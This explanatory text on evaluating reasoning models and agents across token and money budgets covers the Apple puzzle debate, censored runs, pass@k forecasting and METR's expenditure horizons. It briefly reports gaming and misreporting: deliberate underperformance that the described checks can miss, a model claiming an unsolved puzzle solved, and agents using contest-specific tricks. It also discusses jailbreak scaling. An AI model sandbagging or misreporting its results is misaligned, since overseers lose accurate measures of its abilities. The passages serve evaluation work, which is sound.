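In June 2025, a paper by researchers at Apple started an argument about whether reasoning models had failed a test or the test had failed them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

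- Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.
- Checker Jumping, where red and blue counters on a line have to swap sides.
- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
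- Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones.

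As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, though most were far below the token limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the test design had caused the failures. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper's text. One argument was that the answers were too long. The table below shows how many tokens the solutions need at about 10 tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would write a perfect list of moves if it got each move right 99% of the time.

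| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

A limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the list of moves for 12 disks but not 13, so failing to list the moves for 15 disks is no evidence about reasoning. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison similarly describes puzzles that grow until models run out of output tokens. But most of the models had collapsed before reaching 9 disks, and the list for 9 disks takes only about 8% of the limit.

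Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the token limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply had seemed to explain the collapse by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at 6 or 7 disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

The revised reply argues that the models chose to stop. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This is a good explanation for lists that break off, but it doesn't explain lists with illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12 disks.

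*BeyondBench* (2025), a separate set of reasoning tests, includes a clear example of such a mistake. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was given a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 7 disks, which takes 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued, and said at step 63 that it had solved the puzzle, although it still had budget left.

A steady error rate may explain the sudden drop in accuracy. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so an error rate of 1% per move is enough to lower a model's accuracy from 73% at 5 disks to 8% at 8 disks, even if its reasoning doesn't change. However, a steady error rate wouldn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles, or why the first mistake came earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

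Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so even a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Those results are not evidence of inability. But three pairs can cross in 11 moves with a boat for two, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that case too. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

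Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise rate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it, but they could still produce a correct method.

This fits with Apple's finding that models did no better when they were given the method. Both results suggest that the difficulty was writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake. That is a real weakness for anyone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without tools, but someone who only needs the puzzle solved can have the model write a program.

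An evaluator can investigate further by varying how much the model must keep track of. *LEAD* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the strategy in the prompt. In one set-up, the model works through the whole puzzle in a single long record; in another, it sees only the current position and gives the next move. If a model chooses single moves correctly but fails over the long record, it can apply the strategy but struggles with the length of the task.

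Researchers still disagree about why the models wrote less on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a built-in limit, and Lawsen to a preference for shorter answers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisited Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, suggests the models may have implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. In *BAGEN*, models kept predicting success in runs that were about to fail, which makes that explanation somewhat harder to believe, although the tasks and models were different.

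The Apple paper's evidence supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. Reasoning models from early 2025 failed puzzles that they had plenty of room to solve, even when they knew the method. These failures don't establish a fundamental barrier, because some of the same models could solve a much larger puzzle by writing a program. The large differences between models on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task suggest that the point of collapse also depends on the model.

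### When more reasoning lowers the score

A longer run gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. On the easiest puzzles in the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. Medical answers in McFadyen and colleagues' study similarly got worse with revision.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report that such losses are common. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly under one token limit and wrongly under a higher one, ignoring answers that the limit had cut short. This happened on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, with the highest rate for Llama 3 8B on GPQA. They attribute the losses to overthinking.

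The problem with this explanation is that a higher limit can't cause overthinking in an answer that was already complete under a lower one. The prompts never mentioned the limit, and the researchers set the models to choose the top-ranked token every time, so a model that finishes an answer in 600 tokens under a limit of 1,024 should write exactly the same answer under a limit of 4,096.

The changes more likely come from small differences in how servers process the same request. Llama 3 8B, for example, ran on three companies' servers. Its average score on school maths fell only from 68.7% at 1,024 tokens to 67.0% at 4,096, so it must have gained nearly as many correct answers as it lost. Guedes de Souza and Panisson could test this by asking every question twice under the same token limit and counting the answers that change.

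In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) changed the instructions, which a model can respond to. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On those problems, four large models got 40% right with ordinary prompts and about 67% right when the prompt asked for a brief answer, such as one under 50 words for a maths problem. With the same brief-answer prompts, three small models lost about 3 points.

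Part of that gain probably comes from how Hakim chose the problems. If someone picks out the questions a student got wrong and asks them again in different words, the student will usually do better, whatever the new wording. Hakim chose problems that the small models had done well on, and those models did slightly worse when asked again. Testing the same brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems would show whether brevity helps in general.

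Asking for brief answers doesn't always seem to help. On BoolQ, a reading test, it left large models slightly further behind small ones. Asking for an answer with no reasoning lowered accuracy for both large and small models. Hakim also reports that large models overtook small ones on maths and science once they had to be brief, but those comparisons used only 13 and 11 problems.

Whether a drop in score at a larger budget reflects ability or performance depends on what it takes to recover the score. The elicitation gap is measured from the best result at any budget up to the maximum. If a model scores 70% on a benchmark with 1,000 tokens and 65% with 10,000, the 70% counts towards its capability. The drop reflects performance, because anyone can recover the higher score by setting the lower limit.

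As with prompts, the evaluator should use development tasks to settle on one rule for setting the budget across the whole benchmark, rather than choose the best budget for each question after seeing the answers. On a question with four options, a program that guesses independently under each of seven budgets has an 87% chance of being right at least once.

Sometimes stopping at the right time is part of the ability. If an engineer asks an agent to repair a program overnight, nobody will be there to stop it once the program works. An agent that fixes the program at midnight and breaks it again by morning has failed at the job, even though it could write the repair.

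### What remains after the checks

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. Of the failed runs, 25 reached the limit and 35 ended earlier. In 6 of those 35, the agent had found a correct answer but submitted a different one.

The evaluator repeats the 25 unfinished runs with 50 million tokens, and 10 succeed. That leaves 44 tasks the agent has never solved. Given a debugger, it solves 5 of them. A human expert then tries the remaining 39 and finds that 3 are impossible because files are missing.

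Of the 60 original failures, 10 were due to the budget, 6 to the choice of answer, 5 to a missing tool and 3 to faulty tasks. The other 36 may reflect a real lack of ability. If 8 of them also reached the 50-million-token limit, they may still be budget failures, and the evaluator should list them separately. For the remaining 28, the evaluator could reread the instructions for extra demands, such as an awkward answer format, and try a few more runs, since a single failure can be bad luck. Deliberate underperformance can also go undetected by all these checks, because giving the model more tokens won't stop it.

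## Estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs

A run that reached its limit might have succeeded with more tokens, but evaluators can't always afford a longer run. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. Existing methods help evaluators rank models and plan larger tests, but they can't establish that a model will never succeed.

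### Capped runs as censored data

When a run reaches a cap of 2 million tokens without succeeding, the evaluator learns that success takes more than 2 million tokens or never comes. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The same thing happens when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, because researchers know only the minimum time each of them survived. McFadyen and colleagues describe scores from token-capped tests as "budget-censored lower bounds".

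A run is censored in this sense only if it used up its budget.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs at one task with a cap of 2 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.3 million, 0.8 million and 1.7 million tokens, and seven reach the cap. If the evaluator ignores those seven, the task seems to take about 0.9 million tokens. If the evaluator counts them as permanent failures, the agent seems unable to do better than 30%. At least two explanations fit the results:

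- **Slow:** every run would succeed eventually. The token counts follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of 4.4 million and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logarithms. About two-thirds of runs would succeed between 1 million and 20 million tokens.
- **Stuck:** 70% of runs never succeed, perhaps because the agent makes an early mistake that it can't undo. The other 30% follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.8 million and a log standard deviation of 0.7.

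| Budget (tokens) | Success if slow | Success if stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30% | 27% |
| 10 million | 71% | 30% |
| 50 million | 95% | 30% |

To compare the explanations, the evaluator calculates how probable each makes the observed results. Let $F(t)$ be the probability of success within $t$ million tokens, and $f(t)$ the rate at which that probability is rising at $t$. Each success contributes a factor of $f$ and each capped run contributes the probability of getting past 2 million without success:

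$$L = f(0.3)\,f(0.8)\,f(1.7)\,\left[1-F(2)\right]^7$$

$L$ is only about 1.2 times as large for the slow explanation as for the stuck one, so someone who considered them equally likely before the test should now give the slow one a 54% chance. That is hardly a change from 50%, even though the two explanations' predictions for 50 million tokens are 65 points apart.

More runs with the same cap wouldn't help much in telling whether the agent is slow or stuck. A hundred runs would produce about 30 successes if it is slow and about 27 if it is stuck, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The timing of the successes would provide some evidence, but only if the evaluator trusts the assumed shapes of the curves.

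Continuing the seven unfinished runs to 10 million tokens is much more informative. If the agent is slow, about four of them should succeed, and there is only a 0.2% chance that none will. If it is stuck, there is a 76% chance that none will. Continuing the runs would use at most 56 million more tokens, little more than one run at 50 million. If the evaluator didn't save the state of the unfinished runs, new runs with a cap of 10 million would also help, though less efficiently.

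### Separating the ceiling from the delay

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) fits accuracy under a token cap $g$ with a formula that keeps these two possibilities apart:

$$\beta(g) = p_{\max}\,\phi(g)$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the accuracy with unlimited tokens, and $\phi(g)$ rises from 0 to 1 as the token cap $g$ grows. The paper interprets $\phi(g)$ as the probability that a solution fits within $g$ tokens. An S-shaped curve predicted held-out results better than the power law used in earlier work. The best version was the Hill function, $\phi(g) = g^\kappa/(g_0^\kappa+g^\kappa)$, where $g_0$ is the median solution length and $\kappa$ sets the steepness.

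The formula works well once the curve has started to level off. Before that, a low ceiling with short solutions looks almost the same as a high ceiling with long ones. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula predicts 4.8% accuracy at 1 million tokens for a ceiling of 100% and a median solution length of 20 million tokens, and 4.5% for a ceiling of 50% and a median of 10 million. At 50 million tokens, the predictions are 71% and 42%.

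Estimating performance at a budget lower than the one tested is much safer, because the evaluator only has to check which successes came within the lower limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise in testing agents, combined runs capped at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and rescored them at a range of smaller limits. One model gained almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

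Pooling runs with different token caps can underestimate success at the higher cap. Suppose ten runs are capped at 2.5 million tokens and ten at 5 million. Four in each group succeed within 2.5 million tokens, and three more in the second group succeed by 5 million. Counting all 20 runs gives a success rate of 55% at 5 million tokens, but this treats the six unsuccessful shorter runs as failures at a budget they never had. The success rate for the longer runs alone is 70%.

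### How sharp task curves make a smooth total

The steady gain per doubling in AISI's hacking tests makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which could be extended to estimate performance at higher budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that individual tasks explain the pattern better than the total does. In the paper's two agent evaluations, the number of tokens needed to succeed at any one task varied little between runs on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rise in a single task's success rate therefore happens within a fairly narrow range of budgets.

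A benchmark score can rise gradually with budget even if the model goes abruptly from failing to solving each task. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the model solves each one once the budget passes that task's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in budget adds 25 solved tasks, so the total rises in a straight line on that scale. AISI similarly explains that each larger budget reaches another group of tasks with higher requirements, which tend to take people longer.

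The slope of the line therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Adding 50 very easy tasks would cut the slope from 25 points per tenfold increase to 17 without changing what the model can do.

A score can also rise in a straight line and then level off abruptly. If the model can never solve the 25 tasks with the highest thresholds, its score still rises steadily to 75% at 10 million tokens, then stays there. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million and extended the line would predict 100% at 100 million. Real curves may level off too. AISI notes that METR's results suggest steady gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks.

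### Long runs as random walks

Jorgensen and colleagues use a random-walk model to justify an S-shaped curve for each task. The idea resembles the drift-diffusion model of human decisions. In the simplest version, the agent's progress has an average speed $v$ and random variation of strength $s$, and the run succeeds when progress first reaches a distance $a$. The spread of completion times, relative to their average, is then

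$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{av}}$$

Making the task four times as long halves the relative spread, because lucky and unlucky stretches average out.

The same model can describe an agent that gets stuck. If mistakes set the agent back faster than it advances, $v$ is negative, and the probability that it ever succeeds is $e^{-2a|v|/s^2}$. When $a|v|/s^2$ is 0.6, increasing the budget cannot raise the success rate above about 30%.

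The number of tokens needed to succeed varies less for one long run than for repeated short attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts needs about 10 attempts for a 10% chance of succeeding at least once and about 230 for a 90% chance, roughly 22 times as many. If the number of tokens a long run needs has a log standard deviation of 0.5, going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes only 3.6 times as many tokens. A formula fitted to repeated attempts therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a longer run will perform.

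Knowing the usual spread can also help interpret the ten capped runs. The slow explanation requires a log standard deviation of 1.5. If the standard deviation for similar tasks is normally about 0.5, and the curve reached 30% at 2 million tokens, fewer than one run in 100,000 would succeed by 0.3 million. The early success would then be a reason to favour the stuck explanation, or to suspect that the agent sometimes finds a shortcut.

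### Extrapolating repeated attempts

When researchers give models many independent attempts at each task, the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts often falls as a power law, roughly $ak^{-b}$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. *Large Language Monkeys* found this pattern in maths problems, and Hughes and colleagues found it in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

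The pattern is surprising because the probability of failing a given task on all $k$ attempts, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially, eventually much faster than any power of $k$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this exponential fall for individual tasks, using 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts. The power law comes from averaging over tasks, because a few very hard ones remain unsolved long after the model has solved the rest.

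The next table shows the share of tasks still unsolved on three imaginary benchmarks. A model solves half the tasks on the first attempt on each benchmark, but the way its success rate varies between tasks differs from one benchmark to another.

| Attempts per task | Every task at 50% | Rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Most rates near 0 or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
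| 100 | almost none | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% | 1.8% |

(The last column uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with both parameters set to 0.5.)

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of tasks with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. An even spread has $b = 1$, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. The last column has $b = 0.5$, so the same increase leaves about a third as many. The theorem also explains why jailbreaking Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, succeeded faster than any power law would predict. The attackers had broken through on every prompt within their budget, so no group of extremely hard prompts slowed the average down.

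Fitting the distribution of success rates should therefore give better forecasts than drawing a line through the average. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues' version of this method needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why the line does badly. Its points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only after many attempts. Suppose the unsolved share is really

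$$\frac{0.9}{k}+\frac{0.05}{k^{0.2}}$$

The share of tasks left unsolved is 95% after one attempt and 12% after ten. A straight line through those points on logarithmic axes predicts that 0.025% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, about 30 times as high, because by then the slowly shrinking second term makes up most of the total.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, and they fit that distribution to the number of successes on each task. A task with no successes in 20 attempts then counts as evidence of a low success rate rather than a rate of exactly zero. They fitted the method to 10,000 attempts in total across a whole benchmark and checked its forecasts against 10,000 attempts at each task. The method matched or outperformed earlier methods in every comparison.

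They also recommend spending extra attempts on the hardest tasks, because learning whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts. Focusing on hard tasks helped most in simulations that mixed a few very hard tasks with many easy ones, though the benefit was hard to isolate in the real data.

The method assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% with enough attempts, and it can't test whether some tasks are impossible for the model. If the true success rate is 0.1%, 50 attempts have a 95% chance of all failing, so an evaluator can hardly distinguish that rate from zero. But with 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas it would never succeed if the rate were zero. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent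 that learns from its earlier failures or an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last refusal.

### Using forecasts to rank models and plan tests

Comparing models takes less data than predicting their scores at a large budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. They used Bayesian fits, which combine prior assumptions about the curves with the results. The full evaluation consisted of five runs at each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.8 billion tokens per model. Even 20 short runs at every task would use at most 2.1 billion tokens per model.

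A ranking of models at a small budget may not hold at a large one, since one model may level off early while another keeps improving. Evaluators can still use it to choose which models to test at the large budget.

Forecasts can also help the evaluator decide which runs to pay for. The evaluator should find the smallest budget at which the plausible explanations give different predictions, which was 10 million tokens in the earlier example, and choose tasks that probably need about that many tokens, judging by how long humans take to complete them.

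The evaluator can check a forecasting method by taking finished runs of 50 million tokens, hiding everything after the first 2 million and trying to predict the rest. This check is limited, because a method that works on old models may fail on a new one. Jorgensen and colleagues report that new models begin to succeed on tasks where success is hard to predict from limited data and older models.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, suggests another reason for caution. Some methods improve results only up to the largest amount of computation per task that the model used in training. Others keep working beyond it, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation" and considers a more recent development. If Tillman is right, the point where an older model stopped improving may be a poor guide to where its successor will stop.

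### Why a forecast can't rule out a capability

In AISI's hacking tests with Irregular, 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen no successes on these tasks, just as on any tasks the model could not solve at all. A forecast for that 8% would have relied almost entirely on assumptions and on results from other tasks.

This is a particular problem for safety tests, because the eventual attacker may have far more money than the evaluator. *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Cerruti, May 2026) argues that a model that seems safe under a small budget may not be safe once someone has a reason to spend more. An attacker can try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them and put more computation into the most promising ones. Cerruti therefore wants evaluators to include computation in the threat model (the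 description of who might attack and with what resources) and to estimate the risk at several levels of effort.

In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) says that safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, $10 million would pay for a million runs. If each independent run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, at least one of the million would almost certainly succeed, but an evaluator who made 100 runs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no successes.

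Raising the budget from $100 to $10 million takes nearly 17 doublings. If each doubling added 2 points, a straight-line forecast would predict a gain of about 33 points. That forecast would be too high if performance plateaued anywhere in that range, and it could be too low if the larger budget let the model solve a new group of tasks. Such a projection can be a good reason to run a larger test or take precautions in the meantime, but it is a poor reason to declare a model safe.

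Brown accepts this limit for agents that work for months, saying that the only way to be sure what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. Such a run may be worth its price even if few attackers could afford it now. Brown expects that some capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, so an expensive run on a few well-chosen tasks can show which capabilities could soon be cheap.

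## Reporting the result and using it in decisions

Testing and forecasting give the evaluator a success curve, but whoever has to act on it usually wants a single number. Someone choosing a product needs a different number from someone preparing for an attack, and a poorly chosen one can mislead even if every run was sound.

### Turning a curve into a number

In a July 2026 note, METR compares the main ways of summarising a curve. Let $s_A(x)$ be the agent's score after spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ the score a human reaches for the same spending. Spending can be measured in money, tokens or time, but comparing agents with people requires a common unit, usually dollars.

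Suppose the task is to make a program run faster, and the score is the speedup in percent. Engineers cost $100 an hour and gain 1 point for every $1,000. An agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then runs out of ideas. With $x$ in thousands of dollars, the two curves are

$$s_H(x) = x, \qquad s_A(x) = \frac{10x}{x+1}$$

| Spending | Agent's score | Engineers' score |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
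| $1,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| $4,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| $9,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| $19,000 | 9.5 | 19.0 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending. For this agent, it is 5 points at $1,000 and 8 points at $4,000. One such score is not enough here because the agent's score was still rising after $1,000.

The **score at plateau** is about 9.5, because beyond $19,000, doubling the spending adds less than a quarter of a point. A different rule for what counts as flat would give a slightly different score, and a curve that never flattens has no plateau score.

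**Spending at fixed score** is the amount of money needed to reach a given score. The agent needs $4,000 to reach 8 points, and it can't reach 10 on any budget. This measure is good for tracking falling costs, but it can miss progress when a new model reaches scores that its predecessor couldn't reach at any price.

A **time horizon** converts the agent's score into human working time. With a budget of $1,000, the agent gains 5 points, which would take an engineer 50 hours, so its horizon is 50 hours. With $4,000, it gains 8 points and its horizon is 80 hours. METR's published horizons are based on tasks that a model either passes or fails. This scoring discards information, because if the pass mark is 5 points, an agent that gains 4.9 gets the same result as one that gains nothing.

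The **expenditure horizon** is the largest common spending at which the agent still matches the human:

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Here the curves for the agent and the engineers cross at $9,000, but the saving from using the agent is greatest at about $2,160, where the next dollar buys the same improvement from either. By then the agent has gained 6.84 points, which would have cost $6,840 in engineers' time. After that the manager should switch to engineers, provided the agent's changes haven't made further improvements harder to find.

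The expenditure horizon depends on the human curve as much as on the agent's. If engineers needed $2,000 per point, the horizon would rise from $9,000 to $19,000 with no change in the agent. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the horizon will have no finite value, but the ratio of costs at a fixed score would still be usable. In the example, the agent costs a fifth as much as an engineer at 5 points and half as much at 8.

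### Which number suits which decision

Ordinary users need to know how a model scores at a price they would pay, with the tools they have, counting only the answer they would see. The cost should include checking that answer. GDPval, a 2025 set of workplace tasks that METR describes, counts the time and money experts spend reviewing a model's work and redoing it when necessary. Reliability may also matter more than the average score suggests. A company that wants to stop checking every invoice gains little if a model improves from 40% to 45% correct, but a great deal if it improves from 95% to nearly 100%.

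To assess the risk from a well-funded attacker, the evaluator needs the highest score the model can reach within that attacker's budget, counting repeated attempts if the attacker can tell which one worked. The low end of the curve also matters because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it indicates what people with few resources could do, and they far outnumber well-funded attackers.

To measure how fast models improve, the evaluator should test old and new models with the same procedure at the same budgets. The tests should cover more than one budget because the rate of improvement can be higher at a larger one, as it was in AISI's hacking tests.

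Checking a result against a safety threshold calls for more caution than the other uses. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model succeeds in 20% of attempts. A measured 15% with a margin of error of 8 percentage points doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. A precise 15% doesn't show it either if the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested and an attacker could use a larger one. In both cases, evaluators should report that the result is inconclusive, and the company needs to have decided beforehand what it will do then.

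### Agents against engineers on a real problem

Experiments support the crossing curves. *RE-Bench*, published by METR researchers in 2024, set AI agents and human experts the same research engineering problems. The agents outperformed the humans at small budgets but fell behind at large ones. *PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern.

Even if an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. METR (2026) explains why by comparing research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, its second run finds them already bare, while a person with a ladder can keep picking.

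METR then measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and produced a 9.8% speedup. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up because they were too low for those six records. The interviews and scaled estimates suggested about 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

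METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up training, starting from the March 2026 record. Timings vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore retimed the promising versions at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 came first, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

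These horizons change a great deal with the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, even the order of the two models reverses. The true human cost is probably above $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records. Including those hours might double the human cost and lengthen the agents' horizons.

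The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that would be useless for training other models, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. But experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would have needed fewer of them, though it doubts that the savings would have changed the horizons much.

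The study also provides little evidence about the models now in use. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 among newer models that METR didn't test. METR also measured agents working alone, but researchers mostly work with them. A person who gives the agent the easy improvements and keeps the hard ones could do better than either curve.

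### Whole curves or fixed budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, along with the rules on feedback, resubmission and repeated runs. AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how reach and reliability vary with the budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Brown also calls for performance curves. Brown wants developers' safety frameworks to account for the large amounts of computation that people could realistically use.

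The case for a fixed-budget or cost-controlled score is that developers can raise accuracy by spending more. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) warns that maximising accuracy can lead to unlimited cost. In a passage that METR quotes, the paper reports that AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost nothing on the first try, but over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ignores cost, a developer can take first place by retrying more often, without a better model or method.

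Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks at $1 per task. Agent B runs the same model ten times on each task, keeps any answer that passes the tests, and solves 58% at $10 per task. A buyer can't judge B's design from this lead until someone also tests A at $10 per task. A fixed budget also keeps results comparable over the years and is closer to what ordinary users spend.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues object to scores without costs, and a curve shows the cost of every score on it. Curves let readers compare models at $1 and also at other budgets, which a single score at $1 doesn't allow. The disadvantage of curves is that their upper end is expensive to measure, so it makes sense to reserve the largest budgets for decisions that depend on them. A company choosing a model to sort its email, for example, doesn't need the score at 50 million tokens.

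Time is a harder limit than money. As Brown has argued, the only sure way to learn what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month, and a developer may not want to wait that long before releasing a model. The longest MirrorCode run took 19 days. If evaluators have four weeks with a new model, a run of that length leaves nine days, which isn't enough to fix a bug and repeat the full run.

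One partial answer is to start the longest runs on an earlier version of the model, though the final version may behave differently. Another is to continue testing after a limited release and widen access as results come in. This works only while the developer can still withdraw the model, so the long runs on open models have to be finished before the weights are public.

### What falling prices do to a result

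A score at a given cost goes out of date as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

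MIRI fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimated a much faster rate. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on the averaging method. The highest figure is largely due to o1, an early reasoning model that was unusually expensive to run.

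The rates lead to very different predictions for something that costs $50,000 today:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 |
| 73-fold | $680 | $9 |

In Brown's example, the cost of a capability falls from $1 million to $100 in a year, which is a 10,000-fold drop. At 73-fold a year, that drop would take just over two years, and at 10-fold a year it would take four.

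If prices fall by a factor of $r$ a year, an evaluator who wants a result to remain valid for $t$ years against an attacker with budget $B$ should test with

$$B_{\text{test}} = B \times r^t$$

If an attacker can spend $100 per task and prices fall 10-fold each year, a result meant to last two years requires testing at $10,000 per task. That is probably more than is needed to judge one particular model, because part of the fall in prices comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones and from models that reason more concisely. Those models will have their own safety tests. The tested model itself becomes cheaper to run only through cheaper hardware and better software for running models.

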